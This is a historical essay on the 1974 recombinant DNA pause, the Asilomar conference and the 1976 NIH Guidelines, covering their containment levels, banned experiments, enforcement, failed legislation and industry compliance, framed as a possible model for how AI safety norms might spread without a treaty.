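# The NIH recombinant DNA guidelines: how they spread abroad without a treaty, and what that shows for AI safety norms

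## The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

The NIH Guidelines are safety rules for research on recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms, usually to copy the result inside a bacterium. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued them in June 1976. The rules had no legal force outside the United States, and no treaty obliged other countries to follow them, yet research councils and governments in much of the world copied or adapted them. *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) cites a survey published in 1980 that found that twenty-eight countries had such guidelines and that fifteen of them had modified the American ones. The episode interests people who work on AI safety because AI developers have also begun to write safety rules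 for themselves without a treaty, and it is an open question whether such rules can spread in the same way.

The NIH rules grew out of a pause that biologists imposed on themselves in July 1974 and the conference that ended it in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast.

### Making recombinant DNA

The method needs a cutting enzyme, a carrier and a host. Restriction enzymes are proteins, made by bacteria, that cut DNA at particular points. In spring 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, then found that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends. It cuts the two DNA strands at slightly different places, so each fragment ends in a short single-stranded tail. The tails of any two fragments cut by EcoRI will pair with each other, even if one fragment comes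 from a toad and the other from a bacterium.

The carrier is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, separately from the chromosome. The researcher cuts the ring open, mixes in the foreign fragments, lets the tails pair and seals the joins with a second enzyme. The researcher then puts the ring into a living bacterium, the host, which copies the foreign DNA along with the plasmid as it multiplies. One *E. coli* cell can become a hundred billion in a day. Most early workers used *E. coli* K-12, a strain that came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s and had since become standard laboratory stock.

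Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford put these steps together by the spring of 1973. They joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and got *E. coli* to copy the hybrid. Cohen describes in *The Manipulation of Genes* how his group then did the same with genes from *Staphylococcus aureus*, an unrelated bacterium, and from the toad *Xenopus laevis*. An earlier Stanford method of joining DNA had needed six enzymes. Mertz recalled in the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025) that probably nobody outside Stanford could have attempted it, but a bright high-school student could have managed her two-enzyme version. This new ease largely explains why biologists began to worry about one another's experiments as well as their own.

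### Berg's experiment with the monkey virus

The first alarm came before the work with EcoRI. Paul Berg, a professor of biochemistry at Stanford, wanted to use simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus, to carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. Mertz, who worked in his laboratory, wanted to do the reverse and put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, which would copy them in bulk. In June 1971 she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object.

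SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If bacteria carrying the virus's genes escaped and settled in people, they might keep producing those genes inside the body and spread from person to person, becoming a contagious cause of cancer. Nobody had demonstrated any step in that chain. SV40 had also contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, yet data on several million recipients suggested no change in the rate or type of cancer. The comparison was imperfect, though, because gut bacteria, unlike a dose of vaccine, keep multiplying.

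Berg was indignant at first, but after asking colleagues he could not convince himself that the risk was zero. By the end of 1971 he had put off inserting the hybrid into *E. coli*. He later said that he would have taken the risk if he had been the only one exposed, but doubted that he could decide for the people around him.

### From the Gordon Conference to the Berg letter

One scientist's restraint did not bind others. From 11 to 15 June 1973 the field's specialists met in New Hampshire for the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting, where Boyer talked about joining the two resistance plasmids. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss hazards. Of some ninety people present, seventy-eight voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences. The vote to publish the letter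 was closer, forty-eight to forty-two. Singer and Söll (1973) told the Academy's president, Philip Handler, that biologists could now join DNA from, for example, bacteria and animal viruses, that some of the products might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and that a committee should study the problem. *Science* printed a version in September, and at Singer's suggestion the Academy asked Berg to take charge.

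Meanwhile, many researchers were asking Cohen for his plasmid. He asked recipients to promise that they would not put tumour-virus DNA into it or pass it on without a similar promise. This worked only until other laboratories found useful plasmids of their own and he was no longer the sole supplier. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had set similar conditions for sharing his hybrid viruses, but some recipients passed them on without the guarantees. According to Time's *Doomsday*, a few of the people who requested plasmids were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

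Berg's small group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. It decided first to hold an international conference. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University then remarked that if they had any guts they would tell people to stop, and the group drafted a letter as a stopgap until the conference could meet. The draft went through two and a half months of revision, and members of the group presented it at meetings in Belgium and at Cold Spring Harbor, so much of the field knew what was coming. In Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, eleven signatories, including Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, made four requests:

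1. Scientists everywhere should voluntarily defer two types of experiment until the hazards were better understood or until there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Type 1 covered new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics. Type 2 covered joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
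2. Researchers should "carefully weigh" any plan to join animal DNA to plasmids or to bacterial viruses, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.
3. The director of the NIH should consider setting up a committee to evaluate the hazards, develop ways of limiting spread and write guidelines.
4. Scientists from all over the world should meet early in 1975.

The pause was therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. The text left most kinds of gene-splicing open, advised care with animal DNA, and did not contain the word "moratorium", which the press and later historians have used for the pause ever since.

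The signatories conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen came to regret this, and argued in 1979 that they had no scientific basis for expecting harm and simply could not rule it out, which was true of almost any experiment. Russell replies that the group reasoned from what biologists then knew, and that later knowledge cannot make the earlier caution irresponsible. Russell's argument is stronger on the question of blame. Cohen's objection to the standard still holds, because a rule of "stop whatever you cannot show to be safe" gives no guidance on which experiments to stop. The letter avoided this problem only because the signatories named two types of experiment.

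### How well the pause held

The NIH acted on the third request on 7 October 1974 by establishing a panel of twelve scientists that became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, promised to stop his own Type 1 work and sent a sixteen-page memorandum around the world proposing that the pause cover four types of experiment. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, a public funder, went beyond the letter by barring researchers it funded from joining animal DNA to plasmids.

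The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". Russell also accepts that a worldwide deferral took place, but he reports that the NIH based that belief on informal talk among scientists and a search of published papers. Neither would have caught someone who experimented quietly and never wrote it up. The evidence therefore doesn't support "universally", and "no known breach of any importance" is probably about right. Conditions were also unusually favorable to compliance. The field was small enough for Berg to know most of the people in it, the pause lasted only seven months, and everyone knew from the start that a meeting would reconsider it.

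Some European scientists objected to the request or doubted its motives. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist with long experience of epidemics, complained in *Nature* of its pompous tone. His reaction was partly understandable, because the *Nature* version omitted a word, which made it look as if the signatories wanted to ban his own long-standing research. On the Continent, some suspected the Americans of protecting a scientific advantage. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a May 1975 interview with Charles Weissmann, who directed the molecular biology institute in Zürich. He recalled someone telling him that the Americans were running a "closed shop": they had built the method, collected the first interesting results, and would probably go on exploring them while a moratorium kept everybody else out. Weissmann passed this on without endorsing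 it. The suspicion does not seem to have led anyone to defy the pause, but it did shape what Europeans asked for. Even before the letter appeared, Weissmann, the Swedish virologist Lennart Philipson and ten colleagues had written to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of scientists founded partly to close the gap with the United States. They asked for safety advice and for special high-risk laboratories in Europe so that the work could go ahead there.

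### Who came to Asilomar, and what stayed off the agenda

Berg saw that an American meeting would carry little weight abroad. He wrote to Sydney Brenner of Cambridge and to EMBO's chairman, Niels Jerne, that non-Americans had to help produce the recommendations as well as attend. Brenner accepted and became a dominant figure at the conference, while Jerne dropped out. European governments paid about $6,000 through EMBO towards Western European scientists' travel.

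The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, with about 150 participants. Counts of the foreigners differ. Donald Fredrickson, who later issued the 1976 rules as NIH director, gives about 90 invited Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, counted 86 Americans and 53 foreigners from about sixteen countries. Cassata and de Chadarevian put the foreign share at almost a third, with thirty-five Europeans. The foreigners included a Soviet delegation. A handful of lawyers also attended, as did sixteen journalists, who had to agree to publish nothing until the conference ended. Nobody represented an organisation, and Berg settled the final list of participants himself.

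The Asilomar programme was deliberately technical and did not cover biological weapons. Two drafts of the Berg letter had contained a paragraph urging scientists, citizens and officials to prevent the use of the new methods in such weapons, but the group cut it. Watson later explained that the paragraph would have raised questions involving classified data, and that nobody thought a moratorium would stop the army or the CIA. Russell finds the first reason weak, since in 1974 the worry concerned uses that did not yet exist, and he suspects that the group wanted to avoid a sensation. The idea was already known by the time of Asilomar. Weeks after the letter came out, Martin Kaplan and Ole Maaløe pointed out at the Pugwash conference of scientists in Austria that *E. coli* with a toxin gene might produce the toxin in bulk.

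The conference also left out ethics. At a meeting in Davos in October 1974 on the wider implications of gene-splicing, Berg made clear that he was interested only in public health. The activist group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter, whose signatories included the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. The signatories argued that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves alone, and wanted the pause to continue until others had a way to take part. They compared the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes. Organisers handed out copies of the letter, but the conference never formally discussed it. Limiting the subject to laboratory accidents gave the participants a question they had some hope of settling in three and a half days, but it also meant that any resulting rules would cover only accidents.

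### The argument, the lawyers and the vote

Participants found it hard to agree even on accidents. Three working groups had prepared reports. The group on plasmids proposed six classes of experiment with matching precautions. The group on animal viruses thought that existing rules for handling cancer viruses would mostly be enough, but Lewis dissented, arguing that such work should wait for safer carriers. The group on animal and plant DNA put "shotgun" experiments in its highest class. In these experiments, researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and clone the pieces without knowing what they contain, so they might unknowingly clone a dormant tumour virus or a toxin gene.

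Anderson asked the plasmid panel how many of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted to too little experience. He and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, which bore directly on how dangerous the experiments were, but the conference moved too fast for participants to absorb it. Watson now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions, and Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, like Watson a Nobel laureate, feared that the panel's recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Brenner shared that fear, but he wanted guidelines so tight that nobody could call them self-serving, which could be loosened later.

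On the evening of 26 February, lawyers addressed the scientists. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania said that the public had a right to act through its legislature, even to make mistakes. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and added that the US secretary of labor might have final authority over the scientists' laboratory rules under occupational safety law. These legal warnings frightened people more than anything else that week. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Capron recalled the message that if the scientists did not take the lead in being careful, others who knew less and cared less about the research would step in.

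Fredrickson credits the evening with strengthening the scientists' resolve to stand together and persuading the organisers that they needed a definite result by the next day. That seems right, although the organisers had wanted consensus from the start, and Baltimore had said on the first morning that there was nobody else to turn to if the meeting failed. The lawyers gave them a vivid picture of failure. The organising committee sat up that night writing a statement and cut the plasmid group's six classes to four.

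The next morning Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner forced one on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and the proposition passed overwhelmingly. Singer then gave Berg a note advising him to put the whole statement to a vote, since he was likely to win. Berg called the vote as the lunch bell rang, while the text was still changing, and Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg.

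### What the conference agreed

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), came out in June 1975. It rests on two principles. Experimenters should build containment into the design of their experiments, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

Containment means keeping the organisms from getting out, or from surviving if they do. Physical containment relies on rooms, equipment and working practices. Biological containment, which Brenner championed at the meeting, relies on weakening the host bacterium and the vector that carries DNA into it, so that neither can live or spread outside the laboratory. The organisers expected weakened strains to improve safety by many orders of magnitude. The organisers combined the two kinds of containment in four levels, which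 the NIH later reworked into its own scales, P1 to P4 for laboratories and EK1 to EK3 for hosts.

| Level of risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions, each level adding to the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | No food, drink or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates and simpler organisms, in the safest available host | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
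| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses; DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates; in both cases mostly with weakened hosts | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure below that of the surroundings |
| High | Work that could produce an organism capable of severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks; showers; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested weakened hosts |

The organisers thought that nobody should yet do three kinds of experiment, which fell outside the four levels, in any existing facility: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a recombinant culture that could make harmful products. In practice, cloning mammalian DNA also stayed on hold, because it required hosts proven unable to grow outside the laboratory, and biologists were still building those hosts in February 1975.

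Berg and colleagues admitted that the ranking was guesswork. They called the assignments interim, to be moved up or down with experience, and ranked the DNA of warm-blooded animals high because it seemed more likely than other DNA to contain viruses that infect people. The scheme was useful even if the guesses were wrong. Any laboratory could look up its experiment, find the precautions and start work, and a committee that learned something new could move one experiment to another row without debating the whole scheme again.

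The organisers proposed no international body to run the scheme. They noted that national bodies were already drafting codes of practice, citing the January report of a British working party under Eric Ashby and the new NIH committee. They urged individual scientists to follow the statement until those codes existed, and hoped that formal and informal contacts between countries would keep containment consistent for experiments of similar risk. Participants also agreed to make safer hosts and carriers freely available to any interested researcher. On 28 February, the day after the conference closed, the RAC held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States.

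## The United States: the NIH Guidelines of 1976

The RAC began with the Asilomar statement, which was short and left scientists to place their own experiments on its scale of risk. That could work for a few months among people who had been at the meeting, but it was much less useful to an agency that had to approve or refuse grant applications from all over the country. The committee therefore spent the rest of 1975 writing a longer and far more detailed document.

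### Three drafts and a public hearing

In May 1975 the RAC asked a subcommittee under David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the Berg letter, to write a first draft. The full committee reworked it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July. Many people then wrote in to complain, mostly that the rules were too lax, and a new subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter, a biophysicist at Evergreen State College, wrote another version. When the RAC met at La Jolla, California, on 4 and 5 December, its members used a "variorum edition" that set the three texts side by side. They voted on each item and often added their own wording.

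DeWitt Stetten, the RAC's chairman, left the room to telephone Donald Fredrickson, the new director of the NIH, and tell him that the committee had agreed on rules. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Stetten came back with drooping shoulders and mumbled that the director wanted a public hearing on them.

Fredrickson was not obliged to hold a public hearing, because as NIH director he could already set conditions for the researchers the agency funded. He had been in the job only a few months, had barely heard of restriction enzymes, and expected somebody would eventually challenge the rules in court. He thought a hearing would lower the tension and prepare him to defend whatever he decided. Many scientists resented the hearing.

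The hearing took place on 9 and 10 February 1976 before the director's own advisory committee, to which he had added people from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental work. One of them, the federal judge David Bazelon, told him that "the healthiest thing that can happen is to let it all hang out". Fredrickson then sent a list of disputed points back to the RAC, which met again on 1 and 2 April.

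Fredrickson recalled that the changes after the hearing mainly added administrative structure. The written decision he issued with the rules, reprinted in the NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), suggests that they went a little further. The RAC raised the precautions for DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes with *E. coli* and added insect and snake venoms to its examples of toxins whose genes nobody should clone. The December draft would have let researchers release recombinant organisms outdoors after tests that left no reasonable doubt of their safety, but Fredrickson banned all deliberate release for the time being. He left the RAC's scale of risk mostly unchanged, including one step that the committee had settled by eight votes to four.

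Fredrickson released the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. The NIH (1976) described them in a press release as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. The agency sent copies to about 25,000 grantees and contractors and to the science attachés of the foreign embassies in Washington. William Gartland, who was to run the NIH's new Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, left for Geneva the same day to brief the World Health Organization's medical research advisers, and was due to meet officials in Britain and at EMBO afterwards. The NIH meant the rules to spread abroad from the start. It listed influence on foreign organisations among its objectives, and Fredrickson gave acceptance abroad as one reason for publishing quickly.

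### Four kinds of laboratory

Physical containment had four levels, roughly matching those that the Center for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, already used for known germs.

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory. People worked on open benches, the public could walk through, and safety depended on standard microbiological practice.
- P2 looked much the same, but the building needed an autoclave (a pressurised steam steriliser), staff restricted entry while experiments were running, and any work likely to throw up a lot of airborne droplets had to go into a ventilated safety cabinet.
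- P3 needed special construction. Controlled corridors, air locks or locker rooms separated the laboratory from public areas, air flowed inwards, and nobody could handle an open vessel outside a safety cabinet.
- P4 was the kind of laboratory that researchers used for organisms capable of starting serious epidemics. It occupied its own building or a completely isolated part of one, with sealed walls, floors and ceilings. Staff changed their clothes and showered on the way through, and the laboratory had to sterilise its waste and treat its exhaust air.

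Few P4 laboratories existed. Fredrickson looked into letting outside researchers share the NIH's own, including one at Fort Detrick, the army's former biological weapons centre in Maryland.

### Three grades of weakened bacteria

Biological containment was newer and harder to define. The scale applied to *E. coli* K-12 together with its vector, the plasmid or bacterial virus that carries the foreign DNA.

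EK1 was the existing laboratory strain, K-12, with suitable existing vectors. The case for trusting it was that K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy bowel, even when a person swallows a large dose. But K-12 does stay alive on the way through, so it might transfer its plasmid to bacteria that live there permanently. The RAC therefore required plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. Such a plasmid could still escape if the K-12 cell picked up a second plasmid, one that can move between bacteria, from another cell and then passed the recombinant plasmid to a third. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reports that with certain plasmids this sequence is so rare that tests imitating natural conditions usually failed to detect it. People who were taking antibiotics or had digestive trouble were to stay away from the work, since K-12 might do better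 in them.

EK2 systems had to be deliberately weakened, and laboratory tests had to show that a genetic marker carried on the vector would survive outside special laboratory conditions at a frequency no greater than one in a hundred million. This strict limit still allowed some survival. If a day's growth from a single cell, about a hundred billion bacteria, all escaped, a system exactly at the limit would leave about a thousand survivors. The Guidelines therefore always paired a biological containment level with a physical one, so that each could protect against a failure of the other.

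EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments. No such system existed yet. Several people asked the RAC to specify the tests, but it declined, saying that such a system was too far off and that nobody knew which tests would suit it.

The first widely known EK2 host was χ1776, which Roy Curtiss built at the University of Alabama and named for the bicentennial of American independence. He accumulated mutations in K-12 so that the strain depended on substances the human gut does not provide. It could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, and a growing cell bursts without it. Bile salts, which the gut contains, also killed it. By January 1977, Singer reports, the NIH had certified χ1776 with either of two plasmids, along with one system based on a weakened bacterial virus. Curtiss sat on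 the RAC, which evaluated such strains and recommended them to the director. This was an awkward arrangement, though few other people knew how to build or test such strains.

Fredrickson warned in his decision that bacteria this weak might grow poorly even in the laboratory, and that some important research might be impossible with them. χ1776 was slow and difficult to work with. The rules in effect extended the pause on many experiments until biologists had made, tested and certified better hosts.

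### Experiments nobody was to do

The RAC also listed experiments to put off whatever the containment. It accepted that a P4 laboratory with a well-crippled host might hold the products, but thought that the possible damage if containment failed was too great. Researchers were not to:

1. clone DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, such as those that cause brucellosis, Lassa fever or smallpox, or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk;
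2. deliberately clone genes for highly potent toxins, such as botulinum or diphtheria toxin;
3. use DNA from plant pathogens to make combinations likely to cause worse disease or infect more species;
4. release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment on purpose;
5. give a microorganism resistance to a drug if it was not known to acquire that resistance naturally and if the change could compromise the drug's use in medicine or farming;
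6. grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC made an exception.

The fifth ban had a large gap by design. The RAC concluded that it did not apply to *E. coli*, the organism nearly everybody was using, because doctors and microbiologists had already found *E. coli* resistant to every antibiotic known to work against it.

None of the bans covered Paul Berg's postponed experiment with the monkey virus SV40, because the National Cancer Institute rated SV40 as low risk. The guidelines treated putting its genes into *E. coli* as work with animal viruses, which required either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host. In principle, the experiment that had started the argument in 1971 could go ahead five years later if the researchers had access to a P4 laboratory.

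### How the rules placed an experiment: random fragments of primate DNA

In 1976 the RAC put shotgun experiments with monkey or human DNA at the top of its scale of permitted work. In these experiments, a researcher would cut up all the DNA from a tissue, such as monkey liver, and clone the pieces in *E. coli*.

The first reason was that if a bacterium made protein from an animal gene, the product would be most likely to disturb the human body if it resembled a protein the body already uses. Fredrickson's example was a "rogue" bacterium that produced insulin. The second reason, which he considered more concrete, was the worry about hidden viruses already raised at Asilomar, since viruses from a close relative of humans are more likely to grow in humans.

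The researcher therefore had to use either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host. The RAC treated one step of physical containment as roughly equivalent to one step of biological containment. No EK3 host existed, so in practice the work needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

There were several ways down from there:

- If the DNA came from embryos, or from egg or sperm cells, P3 with EK2 was enough, because those tissues are less likely to have picked up viruses.
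- If the researcher first purified the wanted fragment until it made up at least 99 per cent of the DNA, and showed that it was free of harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step on either scale. Purification meant searching through far fewer clones to find the right one, and so fewer chances of copying something nasty by accident.
- Once the researcher had isolated a clone, characterised it thoroughly and produced evidence that it was harmless, the NIH could approve work at P2 with EK1, which a normal university department could manage.

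The same piece of DNA could thus go from a maximum-security building to an ordinary bench. What changed was how much the researcher knew about it. Singer sets out the levels for shotgun experiments with other sources, which fall away as the source becomes less like us:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment in *E. coli* K-12 |
|---|---|
| Primates | P3 + EK3, or P4 + EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 + EK2 |
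| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 + EK2; P3 + EK2 if the species makes a potent toxin |
| Simpler animals, fungi and plants | P2 + EK1; P3 + EK2 if the source is toxic or carries disease |
| Harmless bacteria that do not exchange genes with *E. coli* | P2 + EK2, or P3 + EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that do exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 + EK1 |

The bottom row is the best-supported part of the table, because those experiments had presumably already happened many times in nature. The other rows depended on a chain of plausible assumptions. Nobody had yet shown, for instance, that *E. coli* could accurately produce an animal protein. The RAC's members acknowledged in their introduction that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon" but not known. The eight-to-four vote was on whether DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates such as frogs and fish deserved a lower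 level than DNA from adults. Hogness supported the lower level. He argued that such DNA was less likely to insert itself into human chromosomes, because researchers had found no significant similarity between the DNA sequences of cold-blooded vertebrates and primates.

### Who checked

The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, had the main responsibility. He or she assessed the hazard, chose the containment levels, trained the staff, told them about the risks and reported accidents. The investigator's university had to set up a biohazards committee (later called a biosafety committee), which certified every year that the rooms, equipment and training were adequate. Then the NIH study section, the panel of outside scientists that judged each grant application's merit, independently assessed the risk and the proposed precautions. The RAC handled disputes and evaluated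 new host strains, while Gartland's office received the reports and answered questions. NIH staff could not release money until the paperwork was complete, including a signed agreement to comply.

Some people had wanted the local committees to decide which containment level each project needed. The RAC objected, arguing that study sections in Bethesda would apply the standards more evenly. Fredrickson compromised by allowing the local committees to make these decisions without requiring them to. Scientists chose a central office because they did not want colleagues at their own institutions second-guessing their experiments, but they then had to wait for NIH approval before every change to a project. Fredrickson later thought their choice had been a mistake.

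The only formal penalty for a scientist or institution that broke the rules was the possible loss of NIH grants and contracts. This was a serious threat to most academic biologists, because the NIH paid for most of the work. The NIH also asked journals to have authors describe the containment they had used, which would make it embarrassing to publish an experiment done at the wrong level. But the NIH did not routinely inspect ordinary laboratories. Its staff had to visit P4 laboratories and could visit others if they saw a need. Otherwise they relied on investigators and their employers to tell the truth.

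The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected at the time that it was an irreconcilable conflict of interest for the agency funding most of the research to regulate it too, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He was right about the conflict, but the NIH's power also came from that funding. A separate body without grants to withhold would have needed a law to enforce the guidelines.

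### Why guidelines, and what they left out

A federal regulation binds everybody it covers and can carry legal penalties, whereas the NIH guidelines were conditions attached to grants. Most scientists who wrote to Fredrickson wanted guidelines, while some of the public witnesses wanted regulations, or at least guidelines that would serve until regulations were ready. He chose guidelines for the moment and left open whether regulations should follow. He argued mainly that the science was moving fast and the NIH had to be able to change the rules quickly. Regulation would also have brought in the assistant secretary for health and the secretary of health, education and welfare, and he didn't think the rules could wait, since the voluntary agreements from Asilomar were losing their influence.

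The argument from speed was sound, at least in June 1976, but the one from flexibility did not hold up at first. The NIH promised to review the rules at least once a year but did not specify how it would change them or give anyone discretion to make small adjustments. Fredrickson admitted that the rules stayed practically frozen for the next two and a half years, while every proposed change became a fight over procedure.

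One fight over the Guidelines concerned the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires a federal agency to publish a study of the consequences before it takes an action that may significantly affect the environment. Fredrickson issued the Guidelines before the study, which came out as a draft in September 1976 and in final form in October 1977, because he thought that delaying the Guidelines would make an escape of recombinant organisms more likely. In May 1977 opponents brought two lawsuits. The environmental group Friends of the Earth asked a court to stop all recombinant DNA research. The plaintiff in *Mack v. Califano* tried to block an NIH experiment designed to measure the risks, and lost in March 1978, when the court found that the NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences.

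The biggest gap in the Guidelines was that they bound only work the NIH did or paid for. In July 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Gerald Ford asking him to extend the rules to all research, public and private. In September, Ford's administration set up an interagency committee, whose research agencies readily agreed to use them. By January 1977, as Singer notes, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, the space agency and the energy research agency had all said they would apply the Guidelines to their grantees. That left out foundations, privately funded laboratories and, most importantly, companies. No federal rule on recombinant DNA bound a drug company working with its own money.

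### Cambridge, 1976 and 1977

Some of the pressure to close the gap came from city halls. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected, among them the Nobel laureate George Wald. They took the matter to the city council, where Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing critic of the university, was happy to hear it. The council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day that Fredrickson released the Guidelines. In July it asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop P3 work for three months, and later extended the halt. (The National Library of Medicine puts these hearings in the summer of 1977, which is a year late.)

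The council then appointed a review board of local residents, most of them not scientists. The board spent months questioning both sides, and in January 1977 recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council passed an ordinance to that effect in February and set up a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to visit laboratories and review the containment of proposed experiments. The ordinance applied to everyone doing this work in the city, including those with private funding whom the NIH Guidelines did not cover.

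Fredrickson thought that a "Balkanization" of the research, with different rules in every town, was among the most serious threats of the period, and hearings in Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York worried him too. The fear was reasonable, but Cambridge is weak evidence for it. Its residents were in no position to devise their own risk classes, so they adopted the NIH's, added some conditions and made the result compulsory. A detailed text that others have already argued over is very convenient for city councils and foreign governments with little expertise of their own.

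### The bills in Congress

The interagency committee concluded that only a new federal law could extend the Guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the country. Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger had already introduced the first bills in February 1977, and ten more followed in the same Congress. Some would have stopped all the research until its risks had been assessed, and others would have licensed laboratories and researchers. Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, in April 1977. It drew on the interagency committee's outline, but he then rewrote it radically.

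Supporters of a law disagreed about whether it should override local rules. Universities and companies did not want to face a different code in each city, while people in places like Cambridge saw no reason why federal law should stop them from setting stricter rules. In February 1977, the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including the heavy penalties. Any indifference they still had disappeared two weeks later, at an acrimonious forum on genetic engineering at the National Academy of Sciences. They and their societies lobbied hard, and enthusiasm in Congress cooled over the next year.

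According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for members of Congress (Johnson, 1982), S. 1217 cleared its Senate committee in July 1977, but the majority leader had it laid aside in October. A House bill, H.R. 11192, cleared its committees in the spring of 1978. Neither reached a floor vote. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a much milder bill, S. 2234, which would only have required people outside the NIH's rules to tell the government what they were doing. Congress took no action on that bill either.

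Fredrickson was relieved that the legislation failed, and complained of "medieval features" that kept reappearing in the drafts. It is less clear that the failure was good for safety. Stevenson's bill would have placed little burden on researchers, and without it the government had no complete list of who was doing this work.

### Voluntary compliance by industry

Fredrickson had met company representatives on 2 June 1976, three weeks before the Guidelines' release, and the drug industry's trade association agreed to form a committee to consider using them. Johnson wrote in 1982 that most companies had decided to comply voluntarily. Many also sent their projects to the RAC for approval, although they did not have to. The National Library of Medicine says instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the rules, which seems too strong.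 According to Fredrickson, the department did not ask the regulators to use their existing powers in this way until December 1978, and the Food and Drug Administration was then still announcing plans to propose regulations.

Companies had good reasons to comply that had little to do with the NIH's authority. Visibly ignoring the Guidelines while a dozen bills were pending would have strengthened the case for a law. Companies also hired from university laboratories where everyone already followed the Guidelines, and following the national standard would have helped them in court if anything had gone wrong. But they feared giving away secrets, because the NIH had limited power to keep their submissions to the RAC confidential. Fredrickson still listed this as an unsolved problem after the 1978 revision. Nobody inspected company laboratories for compliance with the Guidelines, so the claim that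 most firms complied rests largely on what the firms said.

### Known breaches

A few violations came to light where the NIH did have authority. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the rat gene for insulin, used the plasmid pBR322. The RAC had endorsed it, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. The group destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. *Science* made the episode public that September, and a Senate subcommittee took it up in November. The NIH certified the same plasmid a few months after the experiment, so nobody was in danger. But the case showed that a good laboratory in a race might not wait for certification, and that outsiders could easily fail to notice.

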